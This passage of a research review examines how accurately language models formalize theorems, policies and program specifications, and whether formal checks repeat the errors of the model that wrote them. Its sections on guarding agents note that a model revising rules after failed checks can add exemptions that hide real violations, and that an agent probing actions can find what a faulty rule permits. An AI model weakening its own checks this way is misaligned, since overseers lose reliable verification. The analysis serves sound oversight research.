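Most texts have no set of worked cases, so someone has to compare the formula with the original. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 227 statements from four university mathematics textbooks. The models had to state each theorem in Lean without proving it. The researchers counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two other models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored it at least 9 out of 10.

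The main system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could request a draft from a specialised model, search Lean's library and run the compiler. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% passed both judges. Three people read all 67 translations that compiled but did not pass both judges, and by majority found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. An expert read 70 of the accepted translations and found three wrong. After correcting for both kinds of error by the judges, about 61% of the agent's translations were faithful.

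One of the agent's errors shows how hard such faults are to see. The textbook says that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's version looks the same, but Lean's library defines the "inverse" of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity, so the theorem as stated is false. One of the three reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10, and the others gave it 5 and 2.

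The researchers also switched the agent's tools on and off. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, of which the judges accepted 45. When it could see the compiler's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but failed the judges rose from 9 to 76. Compiler messages help a model find a statement that compiles, but that statement may not match the one in the book. Among runs with compiler feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24.

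These rates depend on how accurate the judges are. To test the judges, three people read 60 random statements as translated by Aristotle, a different system. The two-judge rule agreed with the human majority on 44 of the 46 translations it accepted and 10 of the 13 it rejected, or 54 of the 59 usable cases. Any two of the people agreed with each other on between 76 and 91% of the cases.

Other judges are much worse. *FOL-Proof* (2026) tests ways of checking translations from English into logic, including judges built on Mistral and Phi models. On one dataset, these two judges accepted 97.8% and 96.2% of the correct translations but rejected only 4.8% and 10.5% of the incorrect ones, so they would make almost any translator appear nearly perfect.

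A fairly good judge causes the opposite problem when the translator is good. Zhang and colleagues added two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which translated the statements in one attempt without tools. 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of the statements for each model. GPT-5.2's own one-attempt translations had reached 20.7%.

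That left 54 rejected translations. Opus 5.5 reviewed them with access to Lean, GPT-6.1 Sol checked the reviews, and they classified only four as translation errors. They attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.2, and some to defects in the textbook statements. In one case, GPT-5.2 had given one translation 10 points and an essentially identical one 2 points. Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and the same procedure missed about one error in six on translations that people had already labelled. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on any reviewer, because Lean proved the two statements equivalent for nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently.

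Simple arithmetic explains the reversal. Let *e* be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, *m* the share of unfaithful ones that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of faithful ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 translations and misgrades 10% of the faithful ones and 10% of the unfaithful ones. If 300 are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of them and 70 of the 700 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them and 99 of the 990 faithful ones, so only 8% of its rejections are correct. In the second case, the measured error rate would be almost 11%, although the translator is wrong 1% of the time.

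The true error rate of the two newest models is unknown. The four errors found amount to about 1% of their translations that compiled, but nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, and the models may have been trained on them.

### Policies and regulations

Rates for company policies and regulations are harder to find, and most of the published figures don't measure whether the translation is faithful. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used Gemini 3 Pro to translate an 88-rule policy into Cedar, a language for access permissions. The policy was written for an AI agent that handles patient records. An earlier team had coded only 23 of the 88 rules by hand. Software checked the new rules for syntax errors and contradictions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether they matched the English.

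The researchers then replayed logs of the agent's past runs and counted how many the rules would have blocked. They also included some rules that Claude Opus 4.7 had copied from existing server code. On the ordinary tasks, with the agent's basic tools, the rules blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. This could mean that the agent broke the policy every time or that the rules were much stricter than the policy. Finding out which would require comparing the rules with the policy's text.

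Measuring task success has a similar weakness, but it favours lax rules. *NOMOS* (2026) presents a system that turned customer-service policies for an airline and a shop into rules for agents. It extracted rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. For the airline, a fairly small model running on local hardware wrote 10 rules, while people wrote 16. Agents succeeded on 47.6% of the tasks under the model's rules and 42.8% under the human ones, but with 50 tasks, each comparison is uncertain by about five points. A missing rule never stops an agent from finishing a task, so a high success rate is not evidence that the rules are complete.

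*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) compared a system's output with human work. Two people independently marked the passages containing rules in four documents and wrote the rules out, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The system recovered 55% of those passages in part of the EU's AI Act, and 71 to 76% in the US health privacy rule, Microsoft's standard for responsible AI and a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. Any rules in the passages it missed would go unenforced.

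The details of the recovered rules also differed from the human versions. In a test of individual models, GPT-5-mini found 93% of the passages, but the conditions it wrote for each rule scored only 0.44 for similarity to the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that finding a rule is easier than getting its conditions right, but it does not mean that 56% of the conditions were wrong. A model assigned the similarity scores, and differently worded conditions can mean the same thing.

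Omission is also a leading fault in access rules. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that turned 714 sentences about who may use which resources into 1,148 rules. The authors graded the rules for faithfulness with help from a model. The most common error was recording a permission or duty only as a containment, which states that one thing belongs to another but doesn't permit or require anything. An automatic check for this error flagged 11 sentences, 10 of them correctly.

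Vernie and Grabmair compared nine models' formalizations of EU law and found that about half of the pairs they compared gave the same result in every case. The comparison can't show which version is right, but it allows a rough lower limit on the error rate. If a provision has one correct reading and seven of the nine models capture it, those seven alone make 21 agreeing pairs out of 36, or 58%, which is more than Vernie and Grabmair observed. Six correct versions make 15 pairs, or 42%. So on average no more than six or seven of the nine can have been correct, and roughly a quarter or more were not. The estimate is crude because the comparison left out pairs with too little in common, and some of these provisions have more than one defensible reading.

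### Program specifications

Researchers often judge a software specification by what a prover can do with it, a measure that depends on both the quality of the translation and the difficulty of the proof. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models write specifications for 164 short programming exercises in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepts about 756 correct results per exercise and could not prove that it accepts any of ten wrong ones.

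The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview from late 2025, passed 28% of the exercises. Experts had written and reviewed a specification for every exercise, but with the same model doing the proofs, only 30.5% of these passed on even the correct results. Most failures are therefore weak evidence of errors in the specifications. The clearest weakness was in writing valid Rocq, since 22% of Gemini's specifications did not compile.

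*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models on 303 C functions. VeriFast verifies programs that manage their own memory, and it needs many hints about how that memory is laid out. People who read the output found that the models preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of the conditions that define what a function requires and guarantees, but only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. The researchers repaired 50 of the failures by hand and traced 94% of the errors to the models' poor knowledge of VeriFast.

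The 92% overstates how often the models translate correctly from English, because two of the three versions of each function already gave the intended behaviour in VeriFast's own language, and the model only had to leave it unchanged. The models also changed what the C code does in about 9% of cases, although their task was to annotate it.

Judging translations by the solver's verdict can overstate their accuracy. In *VeriTrans*, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to translate 2,100 English puzzles into logic, then compared the solver's verdict on each with the known answer. The verdicts matched in 94.46% of cases. But there are only two possible verdicts, so a wrong formula can easily produce the right one. Liu and colleagues say they do not try to settle whether the formulas mean the same as the text.

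In their results, the verdict was right for 99.81% of the puzzles whose conditions can all be true together (SAT) but for 89.13% of those whose conditions conflict (UNSAT). Dropped conditions would produce this pattern. Leaving a condition out of a SAT puzzle doesn't change the verdict, because the rest can still all be true, but leaving one out of an UNSAT puzzle may remove the conflict and make the verdict wrong. So the 11% error rate on UNSAT puzzles may be the better guide to how often the model weakened a text, though it misses the cases where the conflict remained.

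### Is there a floor at 10%?

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing rules for AI agents. It concludes that none showed a rate of errors in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. This does not establish that models can't do better.

The review by Dantas and colleagues relies on old figures. The central ones come from a test in which models described planning problems in a formal language. GPT-4o, from 2024, produced descriptions that parsed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Dantas and colleagues finished their main search in May 2026, before GPT-6 and Opus 5.5 appeared, and when they repeated it in September, they found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed. They rate the certainty of seven of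 their nine main findings as "very low".

GPT-6's error rate on tax forms was well below 10%. In one pass, it got 99.3% of the compared cells right for 2025 and all of them for 2024. This does not refute the statement about open-ended tasks, because a tax form has numbered lines, a fixed calculation for each and almost no words that need interpreting. Even on tax forms, 12% of the sampled cells from Opus 5.5 were faulty.

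The mathematics results suggest that the apparent floor in error rates comes instead from errors in grading. If a judge wrongly rejects a tenth of faithful translations, even a perfect translator will have a measured error rate of 10%. Studies of open-ended text mostly rely on such judges or on a single reference version, and the tax study found an error in its own reference. The survey's statement fairly describes what researchers had measured by May 2026, but none of these studies has measured well how often the newest models misread an ordinary company policy.

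### How small rates add up

Even a low error rate per rule can make at least one fault likely in a large rulebook. If each rule has a 1% chance of being faulty, and the faults are independent, the chance that 100 rules are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table gives the chance that a whole rulebook is free of faults.

| Faults per rule | 10 rules | 100 rules | 1,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
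| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A set of 100 rules has a 95% chance of being entirely correct only if the fault rate is about one in 2,000 rules or lower. No study described here tested enough rules to establish a rate that low. Even a model that translated 100 rules without a fault could well have a true fault rate of 1 or 2%.

Real faults are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a term will probably get it wrong wherever the term occurs. Faults therefore cluster, and more rulebooks have none than the table suggests. In the tax results for 2024, for example, Opus 5.5 got 98.3% of cell values right. If errors were independent and each return had only ten compared cells, 84% of the returns would be fully correct, but 92.2% were.

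Clustering does not change the *expected* number of faults. At a fault rate of 1%, a rulebook of 100 rules contains one fault on average. The model wrote 1,019 cells in the tax programs. If the 50 cells sampled from Opus 5.5 were typical, about 120 of the 1,019 would be faulty.

How much harm a mistranslated rule does depends on how often cases trigger the error. A wrong line on a form that few people file may do little harm, but an agent or attacker that keeps trying different actions will eventually find one that a faulty rule wrongly permits.

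### Why progress in mathematics carries over only in part

Formalizing mathematics has become much easier in 2026. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, the mathematician Armstrong (2026) describes agents formalizing a well-known theorem about the equations of fluid flow in roughly 48 hours, producing 414,000 lines of Lean. A cheap model wrote much of it and got about 80% right, and stronger models fixed the rest.

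An 80% success rate is good enough there because Lean rejects faulty proofs, so the agents can keep trying until they succeed. Lean can't check whether the theorem is the intended one. To protect that part, Armstrong has the agents write the most important statements first and then "freeze" them, so that no agent can alter them later to make a proof easier. A person who wants to know what all those lines establish has to read the main theorem and the definitions it uses, but not the proof, which makes up nearly all of the text.

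Every line of a regulation says what someone must, may or must not do, so every line is a statement rather than a proof. Lean can confirm that a tax program runs, but it can't detect that a $400,000 threshold should be $200,000.

In mathematics, an agent can also catch many errors in the intermediate steps. If it misstates a lemma (a smaller result on the way to the theorem), it will often find that the lemma can't be proved or doesn't help with the next step. Rules seldom depend on one another in this way. If a model writes $5,000 instead of $500 in a refund policy, the rules on late delivery and damaged goods still work, so they don't reveal the mistake.

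The skills that agents need for a long proof, such as writing valid Lean and keeping thousands of definitions consistent, also help with a 10,000-line tax program. The newest models are also better at formalizing statements, as their results on the textbook theorems show. But while a reviewer could check a 414,000-line proof by reading a few pages, checking the tax program would require comparing all 1,019 cells with their instructions.

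## Does a formal check repeat the errors of the model that wrote it?

Suppose a company uses one language model both to answer customers and to translate its refund policy into the formal rule that checks the answers. If the model misinterprets the policy as exempting every business from manager approval, it will tell a bookshop that its $800 refund doesn't need approval. It may also write that exemption into the rule, and the check will then pass the wrong answer. This is an *inherited error*, a misunderstanding of the source text that appears in both the checked output and the formal rule.

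Many wrong answers have nothing to do with misunderstanding, however, and a formal check is much better at catching those.

### Lapses and misreadings

A model commits a *lapse* when it understands a rule but misapplies it. It may know that refunds above $500 need approval, then add up three items incorrectly or lose track of the approval in a long conversation. In a *misreading*, the model misunderstands the rule, so its answer is wrong even if it applies its own version perfectly.

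A solver catches lapses even when the same model wrote the formal rule, because writing a rule and applying it are separate tasks. To write "(amount > 500 and not hospital) implies approved", the model has to understand one sentence of the policy, but it doesn't have to add up prices or remember who approved what. The solver then applies the formula the same way to every case, so a slip in one conversation can't affect the formula. If the model misread the policy when it wrote the rule, the solver won't catch the error, because it applies a wrong rule just as consistently.

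*NOMOS* used one fairly small model, gemma-4-26B, both to translate airline and retail policies into rules and to act as the agent subject to those rules. As the agent, the model had the policy in its prompt, yet its most common violation was changing a booking or an order without the customer's confirmation. As the translator, it wrote a rule requiring this confirmation, which automatic checks then limited to actions that change something. That rule accounted for 61% of the blocked actions for the airline and 84% for the shop.

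Wang and colleagues' study of non-disclosure agreements also supports this. Having Z3 judge the claims from Claude Sonnet 4.6's own formulas, instead of having Claude judge them directly, cut false approvals from 20.3% to 3.9% of all examples. Some of the models' errors were pure lapses. In 0.7 to 4.4% of cases, depending on the model, Z3 correctly found that the contract settled a claim, but the model missed this when given the same formulas.

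Some lapses recur each time the model is asked. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the full text of an invented law on certifying spacecraft, in which some exceptions have exceptions of their own. The model got 61 of 68 scenarios right. Rerunning the seven failed scenarios ten times each produced 70 wrong answers. A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals. A month later, most of the original errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed.

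A consistent error in applying a rule looks like a misreading of the rule. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the model states the rule correctly before it gets the case wrong. *KLEAR* (2026), a test of Korean language models, classified 514 wrong answers this way and attributed about 72% to failures of application. The most common type, at 56% of the total, was misjudging the scope or conditions of a rule that the model had stated correctly. On the questions from which the researchers built the test, only 42 to 44% of errors were failures of application, so the share depends heavily on the task. Misjudging a rule's scope is also a borderline case, because a model that would write the same wrong scope into a formula has in effect misread the rule.

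### How much protection does inheritance remove?

A check misses a violation only if the output breaks the rule and the formal rule is also wrong about that case. The probability is therefore

P(missed violation) = P(output wrong) × P(formal rule wrong on that case | output wrong),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's answers break the policy and that the formal rule is wrong on 5% of cases. These numbers are illustrative.

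| Relation between the errors | Formal rule wrong when the output is wrong | Missed violations | Per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 0.25% | 25 |
| Half inherited | 50% | 2.5% | 250 |
| Fully inherited | 100% | 5% | 500 |

Without a check, all 500 wrong answers would reach customers. An independent check stops 475 of them, and a check that inherits every error stops none. In the last row, the check passes every answer, so the company's records show a perfect pass rate even though the check is useless.

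*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives limits, for any two error rates, on the share of cases in which both sides are wrong. That share is at most the lower of the two rates, and at least their product unless one side tends to be right where the other is wrong. So if the formal rule is wrong on only 1% of cases, the check misses violations in at most 1% of cases, no matter how many of those errors it inherits from the model. Better translation lowers this limit even if it doesn't make the errors more independent.

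Some experiments with puzzles and scheduling problems show how strong the dependence can be. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models to translate such problems into programs that would find the answer. They told the models to leave the solving to the program, but 85% of the reasoning traces contained some solving, and most of those reached a complete answer, so the researchers could compare the model's own answer with the program's.

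In 84 cases the model's own answer was wrong and its program did a fresh search. Only 32% of these programs were right, and 37 gave the same wrong answer as the model. Another 19 programs did no search and printed the model's wrong answer. When the model's own answer was right, at least 93% of programs were too.

The 37 matching errors may not all be inherited. The model can fail a hard problem twice for unrelated reasons, and an answer it has just worked out may influence the program in ways the researchers did not detect. Still, the program was wrong 68% of the time after a wrong answer and at most 7% of the time after a right one, so errors in the program are far from independent of errors in the answer.

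When a model gets a translation wrong, asking it again will also often produce the same mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* compared pairs of wrong specifications for the same programming exercise. On one set of exercises, 25% of the pairs had the same wrong meaning, and on a harder set 10% did.

### Is a written error better than a spoken one?

The formula leaves out the advantage that someone can correct a formal rule. If a chatbot wrongly exempts bookshops, someone has to catch the error in each conversation, because correcting one answer doesn't prevent the same error in the next. If the error is in a formal rule, a manager who notices it can change one condition, and the correction applies to every later refund. The company can also run old refunds through the corrected rule to find the ones it should not have paid.

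Simpson and colleagues, whose company Aethis builds a system of this kind, argue that formal rules move uncertainty from individual answers, where nobody sees it, into a specification that people can test and audit. The specification also stays the same when a supplier changes its model. In their insurance test, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 96.6% to 100% within a month with no new version number, and a customer could not have known beforehand that the change would be an improvement.

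*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), from IBM Research, makes a similar case for software. It proposes that engineers write and review the specification and treat the code as something a model can regenerate at any time. Design flaws take less work to fix in a specification than in a finished program. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) proposes the same approach for mathematics, where people would review the theorem but not its proof.

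The opposing view is that a proof moves all the risk into the specification and leads people to trust the specification more than they should. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can fix real software and prove the fixes correct, states that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, add that a proof about a program is often a proof about a model's description of the program. If a language model writes the description, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, both can be wrong without any sign of it.

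One example starts from the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. A specialised translation model turned the claim into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is never true, and Lean accepts any conclusion from it, including 51. In another, researchers asked Claude to describe how a database program called Etcd implements Raft, a published method for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude returned more or less the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

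Formal results can also make a system look safer than it is. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) had a model draft customer-service policies in Lean, corrected them by hand and used them to block agents' actions. Without the guard, agents carried out at least 33 actions that the Lean policies forbid. With it they necessarily carried out none, because the guard blocks whatever those policies forbid. But a judge model that read the English policies still found violations in about 6% of guarded conversations, compared with 9.7% of unguarded ones. The judge makes mistakes, and the Lean policies cover only the rules that a check on actions can enforce. A manager who saw only the zero would conclude that agents now follow the whole policy. Wang and colleagues warn of the same danger in law, where users may treat a solver's output as infallible because it is formal.

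Both sides accept that a formal rule can be wrong and that people can correct it, but they disagree about whether anyone will. A company that reviews its rules and regularly looks at cases that passed gets the benefit that Simpson and colleagues describe. If nobody reads the rules, the company may be worse off than with the chatbot alone, because a chatbot may misjudge a type of case only some of the time, while a faulty rule misjudges it every time and its verdicts come with a certificate.

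### Specifications written for faulty programs

The most direct evidence on inherited errors comes from software. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 903 faulty C programs submitted to programming contests. They gave a model a program and the contest's requirement, without mentioning the fault, and asked for an ACSL specification that Frama-C could check the program against. A faithful specification would describe the required behavior, so the faulty program should fail the check.

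The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, all with reasoning mode switched off. The researchers classified each specification by running up to 40 contest test cases and checking which results it accepted.

A specification can pass a faulty program in two ways. Suppose the program should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the first. A weak specification might require only that the result be one of the two numbers, which is correct but doesn't expose the fault. An incorrect specification requires the result to be the first number, which copies the program's error.

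| Model | Valid syntax | Faithful | Unfaithful, program fails | Misled, program passes | Weak, program passes | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 | 156 | 27 | 6 | 303 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 | 103 | 48 | 35 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 219 | 109 | 36 | 33 | 116 |

Each model produced a faithful specification for about a quarter of the 903 programs. GPT-5.5's true figure may be higher, because it tended to write complicated specifications that the researchers' method could not classify.

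Among specifications with valid syntax, 33 of 727 from GPT-5.5 (4.5%) passed the faulty program, as did 83 of 490 from GPT-5.4-mini (17%) and 69 of 513 from DeepSeek (13%). For all three models, more of these specifications were misled than weak, though the difference was small for DeepSeek. These automatic labels need some caution, because a specification that exactly copies a faulty program's behaviour should accept every run of that program, and the published criteria seem to classify that pattern as weak. But people also read 150 of the specifications and judged 48 to be misled and 27 weak.

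The low pass rates make the check look better than it is, because Frama-C often failed to prove correct programs as well. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the requirement and a correct program, only 126 of 500 programs passed. At these rates, if half of all submitted programs were faulty, about 13% of those that passed GPT-5.5's check would be faulty. The share would be 33% for DeepSeek and 39% for GPT-5.4-mini.

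The results are clearer for programs without loops, which automatic provers handle more easily. On these, the valid specifications passed the faulty program in 18 of 184 cases for GPT-5.5 (10%), 46 of 177 for DeepSeek (26%) and 63 of 174 for GPT-5.4-mini (36%). On programs with nested loops, GPT-5.5's specifications passed the faulty program in none of 207 cases, because the proofs had become too hard to succeed by mistake. Only about a third of these specifications were faithful, so GPT-5.5 had not become better at understanding the requirement.

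An informal check did better. In HoarePrompt, a model works through a program in English, noting what must be true at each step, and then decides whether the program meets the requirement. On a subset of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the faulty ones. GPT-5.5's formal specifications accepted slightly fewer of the faulty programs, 3.7% on the full set, but only 25% of the correct ones.

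### What happened when the models could try again

Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested a more elaborate procedure. The model first worked out from the requirement alone what a correct program should do. It was then given the code and wrote the specification, which it could revise over several rounds after seeing Frama-C's result. A judge model decided when to stop the revisions, and could stop them even if the program failed the check.

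With the simple prompt, the three models together wrote 676 faithful specifications in 2,709 attempts on faulty programs. Splitting the work into two stages raised this only to 680, and adding the repair rounds raised it to 799, or 29.5%. GPT-5.5's total fell slightly, from 256 before the repair rounds to 251 after them, and its best result came after the first round. The numbers of misled and weak specifications did not fall consistently either.

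Repair was more useful when the program was correct, raising the number of verified programs from 277 to 364 out of 1,500. A failed proof shows that the specification and the program disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Changing the specification is the right response if the program is correct, but if the program is faulty, the change can remove the condition that exposed the fault.

The same thing could happen with a refund policy. If the model may revise a rule after a check blocks a chatbot's answer, it can remove the conflict by adding an exemption. The model can safely repair syntax errors, but a failed check on a real case should go to someone who knows the policy.

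### Hiding the output from the translator

To keep a model from copying an error into a rule, one can have it write the rule without seeing what the rule will check. Researchers in software testing take the same precaution. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which the share of faults that tests detected fell from 25% to about 14% when models wrote the tests from faulty code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) therefore leaves the faulty code out of the prompt when a model writes the expected results. *SpecGuard* (2026), which looks for faulty tests, does the reverse and withholds the tests from the model that writes the specification.

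Models can write expected results from a plain-language requirement without access to the code, at least on a small scale. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models did this for ten real bugs, and their results agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program under test.

For program proofs, though, hiding the code from the model leads to fewer successful proofs. On correct programs, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that Frama-C verified 18.5% of attempts when the model saw both the requirement and the code, and 9.3% when it saw the requirement but only the function's name, inputs and output type. When the model saw only the code, Frama-C verified 22.7%.

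One contest problem, about counting the cells in a diamond-shaped figure, shows why. The requirement defines each figure by adding a border of cells to the previous one, and the program computes the number of cells in the nth figure as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied this formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately. When it also saw the requirement, it followed the text more closely and wrote the step-by-step definition. The provers could not show that the definition and the formula agree, so a correct program failed.

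Hiding the code from the model reduces its successes mostly on programs with loops. To prove anything about a loop, Frama-C needs a statement that stays true on every pass through it, and a model can hardly write one without seeing the loop. Only 5 of 1,179 attempts on programs with loops succeeded without the code, compared with 94 when the model saw it. Hiding the code made little difference on programs with neither loops nor branches, where 78 of 144 attempts succeeded without it and 87 with it.

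A compromise would be to write the conditions from the requirement alone, lock them, and then let a model with access to the code add only the statements the prover needs. The two-stage procedure came close to this, but its second stage could still rewrite the conditions.

Hiding the details of a case from a model can stop it from solving the case itself without making its programs less accurate. Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, times and places in their scheduling problems with placeholders, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This reduced the models' own solving by 97%, whereas warnings in the prompt had reduced it by only about a quarter. The programs were at least as accurate as before. A refund rule allows the same separation, because writing down the $500 limit doesn't require knowing the amount of a particular refund.

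This precaution stops a model from copying an error it can see, but the model can still misunderstand the same sentence twice, once when it answers a customer and once when it writes the rule.

### From programs to policies

The software results apply only partly to regulations. A company usually has its policy translated before there are answers to check, so the model has none to copy. In this respect, the rates at which faulty programs misled the models probably overstate the risk for policies. The same risk arises, however, if the company supplies past decisions as examples or lets the model revise rules after failed checks.

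In other respects they may be too optimistic. A model has more chances to misread a policy than a contest problem, because contest problems state precisely what a program must do and policies leave more to interpretation. Most policy rules also have no loops and are easy for solvers to decide, so a failed proof would seldom stop a bad answer by accident. But the models in the study answered without reasoning first, and newer ones may well do better.

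A direct test on policies would have the same model answer cases and, separately, write the formal rule, then compare the model's answers and the rule's results with verdicts from people who know the policy. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues more generally that the only way to establish whether a checker repeats a model's errors is to test both on the same unseen cases and measure how often each is wrong when the other is wrong.

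None of the policy studies described here does quite this, but *NOMOS* comes closest. It scored the agent's actions with separate, hand-written rules. With the compiled rules, the share of record-changing actions that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The size of the airline's improvement depends partly on a strict reading of the policy, under which each change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline's rate without the compiled rules is 36.8%.

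The published counts also give a rough estimate of the formula's second factor, the chance that the formal rule is wrong when the output is wrong. The compiled rules were replayed over what the agent had done without them. They would have blocked 228 of 234 violations for the airline, missing about 3%, and 151 of 188 for the shop, missing about 20%.

Most of these misses came from omissions rather than inherited misunderstandings. Of the 40 violations that got through in the shop, 21 fell under two clauses, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself, that the system had never turned into rules. Most of the others fell under a confirmation rule that the system had failed to attach to address changes. An omitted rule lets a violation through however the agent interpreted the policy. People had also prepared the list of conditions that the model could use, which removed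 many chances to misread the policy.

At first, the hand-written rules also failed to catch violations of the two omitted clauses, so the shop's violation rate with the compiled rules appeared to be 3.3%. An audit found the gap, and adding two rules to the scoring raised the measured rate to 6.9%.

Another fault was harder to find because the compiled rules and the hand-written rules both contained it. The airline does not let customers change the flights on a basic-economy booking, but it does let them move to a better cabin on the same flights. Both sets of rules blocked both kinds of change. All 228 actions that the compiled rules blocked were also violations under the hand-written rules, yet some of them were cabin changes that the airline permits. The error was discovered only when another model compared blocked actions with the full English policy.

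In this case, the model that wrote the overly strict rule did not repeat its misreading when it acted as the agent. It proposed the permitted change, which the check wrongly blocked, and someone could investigate the false alarm. If the agent had shared the misreading, it would have refused the customer itself, and the check would have had nothing to block.

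## Does using several models make their errors independent?

To guard against inherited errors, a company can have one model answer customers and a different one write the formal rule. It can also have two or three models translate the same policy, then compare the results. Both precautions depend on the models misreading different rules. Supposedly separate components can fail on the same cases, which engineers call *common-mode failure*, and they saw it in software long before language models existed.

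### The 1986 experiment

In *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The system runs all the programs and takes the majority's output as correct. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

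Engineers used the idea on the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting every output they agreed on, so that nobody had to work out the right answers.

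*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) statistically tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results and counted as a failure if any result differed from that of a carefully tested reference program. Every program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the screening would not filter out faults the programs shared.

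The programs then ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own failure rate, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the shared faults, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. Advocates of N-version programming disputed the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing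 it.

### Why people fail on the same inputs

The students did not copy from one another, so something else must have linked their failures. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already given a reason in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers who work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

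P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty varies from one input to another. A variance is never negative, so two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two figures are equal only if every input is equally hard, and Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, think this probably never happens.

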